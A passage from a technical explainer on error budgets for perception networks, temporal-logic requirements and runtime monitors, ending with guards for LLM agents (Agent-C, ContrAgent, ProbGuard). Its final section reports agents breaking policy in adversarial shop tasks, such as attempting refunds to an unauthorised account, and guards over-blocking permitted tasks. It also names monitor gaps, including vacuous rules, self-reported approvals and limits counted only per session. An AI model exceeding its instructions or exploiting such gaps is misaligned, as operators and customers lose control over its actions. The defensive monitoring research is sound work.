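which is the probability they allow. A network that returned nothing in almost four frames out of five would therefore satisfy this bound. On a real road, 29 metres of worn paint would be enough to cause 94 empty frames in a row, and the chance of meeting worn paint has nothing to do with 0.798⁹⁴.

The calculation also covers only one stretch of 94 frames, but such a stretch could begin at any of the 360,000 frames in an hour. Even if errors were independent, the network would exceed the limit about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, almost 10,000 times the rate allowed for the position error. Correcting this would lower the bound only from 0.798 to about 0.72, and the fact that a factor of 10,000 changes the bound so little is a reason to distrust the model.

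For wrong detections, the researchers do try to allow for clustering. They distinguish "semi-systematic" failures, which persist because successive images are similar, and describe their model for these as conservative. It starts with an error probability p and multiplies it by 1.05 with each further frame. The bound they obtain is p < 0.027, and the following equation reproduces it:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

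But with p = 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 74 frames and the last one is 27.5, which is impossible because they are probabilities. If each factor is capped at 1, the equation gives p ≈ 0.24 instead of 0.027, so the corrected model would allow errors in almost a quarter of all frames.

This does not justify accepting 24%. The corrected result is so lenient because the model makes clustering far too weak at the start. With p = 0.027, a first error raises the chance of another only to 0.028. In the two chains that fit SMIRK, a single miss raises the chance from about 2% to 42% or 89%.

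A chain with a constant r gives a more useful answer. The probability that 143 given frames are all wrong is p × r¹⁴². To keep this below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, r can be at most 0.883 at an error rate of 2.7%, and at most 0.874 at 11.1%. Quadrupling the error rate barely changes the limit on r, so for this hazard the share of wrong frames matters much less than how long each error lasts. In both cases, the average run of errors can last only 8 or 9 frames, or about 2.5 metres of road.

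The 11.1% comes from the requirement that Shahbeigi and colleagues finally chose, an accuracy of at least 0.889. They write that they balanced the stricter figure of 0.973 against other safeguards and test results, but they don't show how. They still use the 0.027 limit to derive minimum values for precision and recall, although a network with an accuracy of 0.889 would have an error rate about four times that limit. Entering 0.111 in their original equation gives a value of more than 10⁷⁸ for a probability, which can't exceed 1.

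They treat fully systematic failures better. If a particular input or a gap in the training data causes an error, they assume the error is certain to persist, and they say developers must eliminate it rather than justify it with a probability. Any reproducible failure found during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions and restarts the safety process. Taken literally, this rule would restart the process after every error, because a deterministic network repeats its errors when given the same images. A workable version would restart it only when the network also fails on new images of the same situation, such as other recordings of worn markings.

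### Preventing long runs

A second sensor can end a run of errors only if it can trigger the response by itself. SMIRK has a radar and a camera, but they work in series. The car brakes only if the radar detects an object, the network recognises a pedestrian and the filter accepts the detection, so a failure at any stage causes a miss. Borg and colleagues chose this design because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK has missed, but cannot counteract sudden braking for a traffic cone. Within 80 metres, the filter reduced false detections from 330 to 23, and without it SMIRK would not have met its limit of one per thousand images.

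If either of two sensors can trigger the response, the system misses a pedestrian only when both do:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has)

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 2% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, they would both miss the same pedestrian 0.04% of the time. If the LiDAR misses 30% of the pedestrians the camera misses, the figure is 0.6%, fifteen times as high. Testers should therefore measure how the second sensor performs in the encounters where the first one fails, rather than its average performance. A second camera with a similar network would probably do badly in this test. A map might do well for road signs because glare and dirt don't affect it, but it won't contain a sign put up yesterday.

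Some remedies take less work. SMIRK's developers could add people in work clothes to the training data of both networks. They could also let an object pass the filter again after a rejection, which would shorten runs if the filter's mistakes are brief. Extrapolation, as in the lane tracker, covers gaps of up to 0.94 seconds, so short runs have no effect, but it does not help with a longer stretch of worn paint.

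Whether anybody will notice long runs of errors also depends on how the requirement is worded. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how to apply an international specification for AI in road vehicles to a stop-sign detector. It starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and points out that the vehicle has several chances to detect each sign, because each appears in several frames. But its final requirement is that the network must detect stop signs in 95% of frames that contain one within 80 metres. Like the recall requirement for the taxiing aircraft, this would accept a network that never detects some of the signs. If all signs are in view for equally long, it could miss up to one in 20 completely.

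The remedy is again to set a limit for individual signs. Hawkins notes that the system's designer can specify in how many frames the vehicle needs to detect each sign. A requirement could read: "For at least 99.99% of stop signs, the network shall detect the sign in at least 6 frames before the vehicle reaches its braking point." These numbers are examples, and each vehicle needs its own.

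## Writing and monitoring requirements in temporal logic

The requirement "The network shall detect the sign in at least 6 frames before the vehicle reaches its braking point" is ambiguous, since one tester might demand six detections in a row and another might accept any six. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. Each formula has a single meaning, so a program can check it against a recording of a drive.

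### Four operators

Linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, treats a recording as a sequence of frames. Simple statements such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing" are true or false in each frame, and operators connect the frames. Take the rule "Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the network eventually detects the pedestrian, and the car then waits until the crossing is clear." As a formula, it becomes

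G(pedestrian → F(detected ∧ (waiting U clear)))

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". G, F and U are temporal operators, and Y looks back in time.

| Operator | True in frame i if |
|---|---|
| G a ("always") | a is true in frame i and in every later frame |
| F a ("eventually") | a is true in frame i or in some later frame |
| a U b ("until") | b is true in frame i or some later frame, and a is true in every frame from i up to that point |
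| Y a ("previously") | a was true in frame i − 1 |

With Y, we can add that the car may set off only if the crossing was clear one frame earlier: G(sets off → Y clear).

Writing the formula raises questions that the sentence leaves open. "Until" requires the crossing to clear eventually, so a car that waited forever for a pedestrian who never left would break the rule. A weaker version of "until" drops this condition. The formula also requires the car to be waiting in the same frame in which the network detects the pedestrian. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can't stop within one frame, so "waiting" has to include braking.

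### Deadlines and margins

"Eventually" has no deadline, so metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators. `F[0,10] detected` means that the network detects the pedestrian in the current frame or one of the next ten.

Plain linear temporal logic can express a time limit only by listing the steps one by one. *Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a university lecture, does this for a forecast that temperatures will stay between 60 and 75 degrees for the next three days:

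X(p ∧ q) ∧ XX(p ∧ q) ∧ XXX(p ∧ q)

X means "in the next step", and p and q stand for the two temperature limits. With an interval, the same forecast is G[1,3](p ∧ q). The 1-in-5 rule for missed pedestrians is just as short, with ¬ for "not":

G(miss → G[1,4] ¬miss)

After any miss, the next four frames must contain no misses. An interval can be in seconds instead of frames, so that the rule doesn't depend on the frame rate.

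Signal temporal logic applies the same operators to measured quantities such as distances. Besides true or false, it can return a robustness value, which shows by how much the rule is met (positive) or broken (negative). For the comparison "x is greater than c", the value is x − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" and "always" take the smallest value, and "or" and "eventually" take the largest.

Suppose a self-driving car measures the gap to the car ahead five times, and the gap should exceed 5 metres.

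| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Margin above 5 m | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Larger of this margin and the next | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | at least 2 |

The robustness of the strict rule G(gap > 5) is the smallest margin, −1, which means the car broke the rule by one metre. The tolerant rule G F[0,1](gap > 5) allows a single short gap as long as the gap is back above 5 metres at the next sample. Its robustness is 1, the smallest number in the last row. If every gap were more than a metre shorter, samples 2 and 3 would both be below 5 metres, and the car would break this rule too.

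Robustness measures how bad the worst moment is, but not how long a violation lasts. Under the strict rule, a gap of 4 metres gets a value of −1 whether it lasts for one sample or for an hour. If a rule combines distances with speeds or confidences, the smallest value also depends on the units, so engineers have to scale the margins before comparing them.

### Following one cyclist from frame to frame

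Signal temporal logic needs a fixed list of signals, but the number of objects in a camera image keeps changing. A rule for a detector has to pick out an object in one frame and find it again in the next. This matters because a car predicts where an object will go partly from what it is. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors had detected her, but the software could not classify her consistently, so it could not predict her path.

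Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic*, introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic for such rules. One of its standard examples is that if the detector labels an object a cyclist with more than 70% confidence, it must still label the object a cyclist with more than 60% confidence in each of the next 5 frames:

G(∀id@x: [C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7] → G(y: [x ≤ y ≤ x + 5] → [C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6]))

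"∀id@x" goes through all objects in the current frame and stores the frame's number as x. As the inner "always" moves through later frames, y stores their numbers. C and P look up the same object's class and confidence in either frame, which signal temporal logic cannot do.

The patent application *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fainekos, Amor and colleagues, 2020) tests the detector SqueezeDet against this rule on KITTI, a public collection of traffic recordings from Karlsruhe. The detector broke the rule in frames 84 and 85 of one recording, where it reported a pedestrian instead of the cyclist. The application also gives a looser rule, which accepts a pedestrian detected with more than 60% confidence within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. The looser rule is appropriate only if the motion-prediction software can handle a brief change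 of class.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a six-frame sequence to show how the logic scores a violation. The detector labels object 2 a cyclist with a confidence of 0.75, which falls to 0.57 in the next frame. The rule then has a value of −0.03, because 0.57 is 0.03 below the required 0.6. In the third frame, the label changes to pedestrian. Fainekos and colleagues score a correct class as +∞ and a wrong one as −∞, but the value of the whole rule falls only to −0.05.

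"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of −A and B. Here B is −∞ and A is 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05, so the value is −0.05. If the detector had been 0.05 less confident in the first frame, the rule would not have applied. Training a detector to improve this score may therefore make it less confident rather than more consistent.

The sequence also shows a problem with identifying objects. In the fifth frame the detector finds no cyclist, and the number 2 goes to a pedestrian who was number 3 a moment earlier, so the monitor would now check the wrong object. Most of these rules assume that a tracker gives each object one number and never reuses it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest comparing objects whose boxes overlap instead. This makes the formulas more complicated and can match the wrong pair in a crowd.

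### Adding space, and what it costs

Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which adds operations on regions of the image. The logic can require a car's box to overlap its earlier position by at least 10% over the next three frames. It can also require that an object which suddenly vanishes from the middle of the image was hidden by something else. The researchers applied the second rule to KITTI's human-made labels and found inconsistent markings of hidden objects in 17 of 21 recordings. In a recording with 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three frames.

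Other checks take longer. In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the number of frames. It also grows as a power of the number of objects per frame, where the exponent is the number of objects the rule compares at once. On a laptop, one rule that compares two objects took 1.25 seconds for 25 frames and 63.5 seconds for 200 frames, about seven seconds of video at 30 frames a second. For 25 frames, a rule that compares three objects took 0.06 seconds with up to 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with up to 40. These checks are fast enough for searching recordings but too slow for use in a moving car.

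PerceMon, a tool that Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built for use while a system is running, stores only as many frames as the rule needs. The researchers tried it in a driving simulator with two rules:

- An object that the detector reports with more than 80% confidence, away from the edges of the image, must have been there in the previous frame with more than 70%.
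- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

With two objects in view, checking a frame took about 7 microseconds for either rule. With ten objects, it took 0.54 milliseconds for the first rule and 0.63 for the second, a small part of the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. But going from five objects to ten multiplied the time by about 39 for the first rule and 27 for the second. If another doubling had a similar effect, 20 objects would take roughly 20 milliseconds, so the tool might be too slow for a busy street.

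The experiment measured speed, not how many real failures the rules caught, and both rules have problems. The first may raise a false alarm when a detector correctly and confidently spots a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because the pedestrian was not visible in the previous frame. The second rule's formula is weaker than its description in words. As printed, the formula requires only that some object in the previous frame meet the condition "if this is the same object, the boxes overlap", which any different object meets automatically. Changing "there is an object" to "for every object" fixes the formula.

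Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, and language models also make them when they write rules for AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A good precaution is to test each formula on a few short, invented recordings for which everyone agrees on the right answer.

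### Consistent but wrong

The cyclist rule compares the detector's outputs only with each other. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* that it therefore needs no ground truth (a record of what was really in front of the camera). Any drive can serve as a test, without the expense of labelling video by hand. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used the logic in this way to compare SqueezeDet with another popular detector, YOLO. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of the researchers work, the rules exposed missed objects, phantom objects and a cyclist, seen from behind, whom the software mistook for a pedestrian.

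But a detector passes the cyclist rule if it labels every cyclist a pedestrian in every frame, or if its confidence never exceeds 70%. "For all objects" covers only the objects that the detector reports, so a detector that reports nothing passes every rule of this kind. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker would show up only in encounters where SMIRK recognised him at some point and then lost him. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects.

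An error budget for misses therefore needs a rule about the pedestrians who are actually present, which is easy to write in the same logic if the recording includes ground truth. A car on the road has no ground truth, so its monitor can count only signs of a miss, such as a gap in the track of a known object or a disagreement between camera and radar.

### How a monitor reaches a verdict

A monitor for the cyclist rule has to remember which objects the rule currently applies to. For every new frame, it does the following:

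1. It matches the objects in the frame with those it remembers.
2. If the rule applies to an object, the monitor checks that the detector still labels it a cyclist with more than 60% confidence. If not, it reports a violation.
3. If the detector labels an object a cyclist with more than 70% confidence, the monitor applies the rule to that object for the next five frames.

In the following example, the rule applies twice to the same cyclist, starting from frame 0 and from frame 3.

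| Frame | Confidence | Rule from frame 0 | Rule from frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | undecided | |
| 1 | 64% | undecided | |
| 2 | 66% | undecided | |
| 3 | 71% | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | 63% | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | 62% | satisfied | undecided |
| 6 | 61% | | undecided |
| 7 | 58% | | violated |

The monitor can check this without storing any images, by keeping one countdown per object that restarts from five whenever the confidence exceeds 70%.

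The verdict is "violated" if no continuation could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "undecided" otherwise. For a safety property, a violation is Alpern and Schneider's irremediable "bad thing". The complete cyclist rule begins with "always", so during a drive it can be violated or undecided but never satisfied, because it could still be broken when the next cyclist appears. "The network eventually detects the pedestrian" can be satisfied but never violated. "The network detects something again and again, forever" always stays undecided, so monitoring it is pointless.

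Many cases are still undecided when a recording ends. If it stops two frames after a confident detection, testers can't tell whether the detector would have passed. Software that checks recordings still has to return an answer, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues provide a weak version of "next" that cannot fail in the last frame. A test made up of many short clips could pass mostly because undecided cases are treated as passes, so testers should count them separately.

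A monitor can check a rule about the past without waiting for later frames. The cyclist rule can be written this way too: if the detector was more than 70% confident of a cyclist at any time in the last five frames, it must be more than 60% confident now. With this version, the monitor detects a violation in the same frame as with the original, but it also gives a definite answer for every frame without a violation. It has to check the objects in its memory as well as those in the current frame, or it would miss a cyclist who has vanished. It also has to make an exception for cyclists who ride out of the picture.

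### Counting errors

The sign detector for taxiing aircraft tolerates at most 6 misses in any 12 frames. Linear temporal logic has no operator for counting, so a formula for this rule has to spell out the possibilities. The most direct way is to list every permitted pattern:

C(12, 0) + C(12, 1) + … + C(12, 6) = 2,510

The formula then requires that each window matches one of these 2,510 patterns, each of which describes 12 frames. Forbidding every possible set of seven misses is shorter, since there are only 792 of them. A still shorter version defines A(n, k) as "at most k misses in the n frames starting with this one" and builds the rule from smaller cases:

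A(n, k) = (miss ∧ X A(n − 1, k − 1)) ∨ (¬miss ∧ X A(n − 1, k))

Here ∨ means "or". This takes 42 definitions, but it is really just a counter written out by hand.

An actual counter is much simpler. The monitor stores the last 12 results as bits, with 1 for a miss, and keeps their sum. If e(i) is the result for frame i and n(i) is the number of misses in the latest window, then

n(i) = n(i − 1) + e(i) − e(i − 12)

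with results before the first frame counted as 0. Each new frame takes one addition, one subtraction and a check whether n exceeds 6. A window of 5,000 frames needs only 625 bytes for the stored results, whereas a list of permitted patterns would be far too long to write down.

Because the counter n is a signal, signal temporal logic can express the budget as G(n ≤ 6). The robustness of this formula is 6 minus the largest value of n, which is the unused part of the budget. If the worst window in a recording contains 4 misses, the robustness is 2, so two more misses anywhere could not have broken the rule.

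Many error budgets don't need a counter at all:

| Budget for errors e | Formula |
|---|---|
| No errors | G ¬e |
| At most c errors in a row | G F[0,c] ¬e |
| At most 1 error in any K outputs | G(e → G[1,K−1] ¬e) |
| At least h correct outputs in a row in any K | G F[0,K−h] G[0,h−1] ¬e |
| At most m errors in any K outputs | G(n ≤ m), with n from a counter |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that a strict rule about an object's class could be relaxed to "4 out of 5 frames". This is the case in the third row with K = 5, so a short formula can express it.

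A single counter is not enough if the rule concerns many objects or a period of time. Metric first-order temporal logic with aggregation adds database functions such as COUNT and AVERAGE. A rule can then require that, for every pedestrian, the COUNT of missed frames in the last second is at most 3, and the monitor keeps a separate count for each pedestrian. The monitor can also count whole encounters, as the proposed limit on completely undetected stop signs requires. In stream languages such as Lola, engineers instead write equations like the one for n(i), and the software generates a monitor from them. Both approaches suit rolling rates, such as false alarms per hour over the last ten hours.

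Even in these languages, a limit on the long-run average stays undecided until somebody fixes the period.

### Bounding the chance of a violation

No learned detector is sure to satisfy any of these formulas, so a requirement may have to limit the probability of a violation. Probabilistic temporal logics add an operator for this. For example,

P≥0.999 [F[0,2] detected]

requires that, with a probability of at least 99.9%, the network detects a pedestrian in at least one of three frames.

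In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Murray (2021) calculates such probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. The example is a car that approaches a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The matrix gives the chance of each label for the object that is really there, the car's controller reacts to the label, and the reaction determines the car's next position and speed. These steps form a Markov chain, from which one can compute the probability that a formula holds.

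One confusion matrix for all distances can be misleading. Suppose the network detects a pedestrian with a probability of 70%, 90% and 98% in three successive frames as the car gets closer. If misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0006

and the network meets the 99.9% requirement. With the average of 86% in every frame, the result would be 0.14³, or 0.0027, and the network would seem to fail. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* therefore lets the error rates depend on distance. It also reports that which detector is best depends heavily on the software that plans and controls the car's movements.

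Clustering changes the result far more than distance does. If half of all misses are followed by another miss in the next frame, the chance of missing all three frames is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. Murray's chain could include this effect if its states recorded whether the previous frame was a miss, but a confusion matrix doesn't contain that information.

Uncertainty can also come from the situation rather than the detector. Tran (2025) describes a method that calculates how likely a temporal rule is to hold, given a range of possible inputs and a probability distribution over them. One of the formulas is true if the gap between two cars becomes unsafe at some point and stays unsafe for the next five steps. It is sensible to limit the probability of this event, because it excludes brief dips. However, the English sentence next to the formula means that whenever the gap is unsafe, it stays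 unsafe for five steps, which would also be true if the gap were never unsafe.

A monitor cannot check a probability during a single drive. For the sign detector, it can only record whether n exceeded 6 in each approach to a sign, and testers must estimate the probability from many approaches.

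## Specifying what an agent may do over a whole task

A pedestrian detector does the same job in every frame, so a requirement can be based on its error count. An agent takes different kinds of steps, such as looking up an order, reading a policy, issuing a refund and writing to the customer. A rule for an agent therefore has to name particular steps and state how they must relate to each other. Four kinds of rule are common.

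| Kind of rule | Example | What the monitor has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Required order | Authenticate the customer before reading an order | Whom the agent has authenticated |
| Forbidden combination | After reading private data, send nothing outside the company | Whether the agent has read private data |
| Cumulative limit | Move at most $10,000 in total | The total so far |
| Duty to finish or undo | Close every file after opening it | Which files are still open |

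### Why a check on single steps cannot enforce them

A check on single steps uses only the proposed call and its arguments. If two runs end in the same call, the check must give the same result for both, so it can't enforce a rule that allows the call in one run and forbids it in the other.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who wanted to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent fetched the order and disclosed its details before authenticating the customer. The identical call would have been correct after authentication.

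The three-step leak is the standard example of a forbidden combination. A ban on reading confidential files or on sending email would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent most of the agent's work. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give a banking example in which the agent may change a file before running a money-laundering check on it, but not afterwards.

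A single-step check can enforce a cumulative limit only by being far too strict. If a task may include up to 50 transfers, capping each one at $200 keeps the total within $10,000, but it also blocks a legitimate payment of $500. Capping each transfer at $10,000 would allow a total of $500,000.

An agent violates a duty by never making a required call, so there is no wrong call to refuse. An agent that must close a file, for example, can still do so while the session continues. The violation becomes certain only when the session ends or a deadline passes.

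Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by including proof of earlier steps in the call itself. If the tool that reads orders accepts only a token issued by the authentication tool, a single-step check can catch any call without a valid token. This works well for rules that require one step before another. It helps less with the other kinds of rule, because an agent carries no token to prove that it has *not* read something.

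### Refusing a call before it runs

Kamath and colleagues built a system, Agent-C, that checks each call against the whole record before the call runs. Developers write rules with five basic forms: one event must come before another, must come after another, must occur in sequence with another, must occur at least once, or must satisfy a condition every time. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or about some step. The rule about orders becomes

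∀t: tool(t) = read_order → ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = find_user ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t))

In words, whenever the agent reads an order at step t, it must have looked up that order's owner at an earlier step t′. Without the ownership condition, a customer could log in as herself and read someone else's order.

For each proposed call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order, through read-only functions supplied by the developers of the tools.
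2. It adds the call to the record and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
3. If at least one continuation of the record would satisfy every rule, the call runs.
4. If no continuation would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a fixed number of failures, it puts an error message into the record so that the model can try a different approach.

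The test in the third step treats rules about earlier calls differently from rules about later ones. If the agent tries to read an order before authenticating the customer, no later action can make the record satisfy the rules, so Agent-C blocks the call. If the agent opens a file that it must later close, it can still satisfy the rules, so Agent-C allows the call. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an "end" event that rules out further calls. If a file is still open, the record contradicts the rules and the run ends with an error.

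To replace a rejected call from an open-weights model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the call and lower the chance of the same call appearing again. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again, which uses more input tokens. On airline tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, prompting again took 6,522 input tokens per turn, compared with 3,885 for rewinding.

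The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each setting, and in these the customer wants something the policy forbids. For comparison, they ran each model without a guard, and ran the open models with two existing guards. AgentSpec checks hand-written rules, and DynaGuard is a language model that judges calls against the written policy. The table gives the results for the shop.

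| Model and guard | Kept all rules | Completed the task and kept all rules | Caused the harm in adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
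| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of ordinary tasks but in 13 of the 17 adversarial ones. In one adversarial task, it tried to send a refund to a different account from the one that had paid, which its instructions prohibited.

Agent-C also raised the share of tasks completed within the rules, probably because a refused call gives the model another chance to find a permitted way to do the task. The gain was smaller on the airline tasks, where Sonnet's share rose from 42.0% to 43.5%, and Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 without a guard.

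### What 100% conformance covers

The 100% result follows from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules before a call, it still does after any call that Agent-C allows. Measuring 100% therefore confirms that the software works as intended, but provides little information about the model.

The proof covers only the rules that somebody has written down, as written. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or who owns it. The refund tool may well check this itself, but the conformance score would be 100% either way.

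Language models can also write the rules, with similar risks. With specifications written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-8B again reached 100% conformance and completed as many tasks as with the hand-written ones. But one generated rule joins six ordering requirements with "or". Each requirement holds automatically if the agent never uses the tool it covers, so that part of the rule has no effect unless the agent uses all six tools in a single session.

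Some events enter the record only because the agent reports them. The shop's agent needs the customer's approval before it changes an order. τ-bench has no tool for approvals, so the researchers added one that the agent calls once the customer has agreed. An agent that misread "let me think about it" as a yes would make the same call, and the record would still satisfy the rule. A safer design would record approval when the customer clicks a button.

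The theorem about complete runs applies only to runs that end normally. If an agent opens a file and then stops without closing it, Agent-C marks the run as an error, but the file stays open. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the data between the check and the call. In a real shop, a warehouse may ship an order just after Agent-C confirms that it is still pending.

### Duties, and conditions the agent cannot control

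Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, expresses each requirement as a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisations from the policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds, such as issuing refunds only within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the operator can tell whether to investigate the agent or the policy service.

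Developers write both parts in temporal logic for finite runs. ContrAgent turns each part into a small state machine that advances with every call, so the time per check doesn't grow with the length of the record. Suppose a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. The agent obtains approval and proposes a refund of $50. This refund would make the guarantee impossible to satisfy, so ContrAgent blocks it and sends the agent a message naming the contract and, where possible, the action required instead.

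The contract stays active while a duty is unfulfilled. If a confirmation must follow every refund, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any missing confirmation at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. Developers can also require the confirmation to be the agent's very next action. ContrAgent then blocks every other action, which turns the duty into a safety property that a monitor can enforce immediately. But no monitor can make a crashed agent send a confirmation. It is better to automate duties that matter, such as withdrawing a temporary permission, so that the permission expires by itself.

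The main live test used SOPBench, in which agents handle customer requests under written procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The procedures permit only some of these requests. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks per field.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | |
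| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer mainly by blocking too much, including permitted tasks. This problem grew with the length of the procedure. With ten or more constraints, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%.

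The 98% depends on how completely the contracts cover the procedures. Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, and the contracts caught 75% of them. They caught 55% of the 95 runs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. Better detection of individual events would hardly have helped, since perfecting the most influential of the tests for these events raised the overall figure by only 0.3 percentage points. The rest of the gap comes from violations that no contract describes.

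ContrAgent can count transfers, but its published list of conditions doesn't include a running total of the amounts, so limiting the total money moved would require a new condition. In Agent-C, developers could supply a function that reads the total from the payment system. The payment system is also a better place to keep the total, because ContrAgent's counters cover only a single session. An agent limited to $10,000 per session could move $50,000 in five sessions unless the total is kept for the account across sessions.

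### Warning before a rule breaks

Agent-C and ContrAgent refuse a call if it would break a rule beyond repair, but sometimes that is too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless, and so is each minute of absence until the tenth, but by then the robot may be too far away to get back in time.

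ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe from its current situation. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "stove on" and "robot in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts in past runs how often each state followed each other state. If n(i) is the number of times the agent moved on from state i, n(i, j) the number of times it moved to state j, and k the number of states that can follow i at all, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

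(n(i, j) + 1) / (n(i) + k)

The added 1 keeps a possible but unobserved move from getting a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, like the one for runs of missed frames but with more states.

A made-up example shows how the warning works. With the stove on and the robot in the kitchen, the robot next finishes cooking in 70% of cases and leaves the room in 30%. After leaving, it returns in time in 60% of cases and stays away too long in 40%. If x is the chance of staying safe from inside the kitchen and y the chance from outside, then

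x = 0.7 + 0.3y and y = 0.6x

which gives x = 0.85 and y = 0.51. ProbGuard warns when the chance falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it warns as soon as the stove is on. With 0.7, it warns when the robot leaves the kitchen, and with 0.5 it gives no warning before the ten minutes are up.

Wang and Wei tested the system on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. After a warning, the system either stopped the agent or added a description of the risk to the agent's prompt.

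| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop at 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop at 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop at 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent at 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, about 87% of runs were neither unsafe nor complete, so the agent stayed safe mostly by not finishing its tasks. Warning the agent at 0.9 led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed ones than stopping it at 0.5. But one run in seven was still unsafe, which would be unacceptable if "unsafe" meant a fire. With stored results, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

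The researchers also tried ProbGuard on Apollo, the driving software, which contains no language model. They report warnings up to 38.7 seconds before a violation, but with the threshold that produced this figure, 0.7, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe test. With a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the earliest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation, though in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before.

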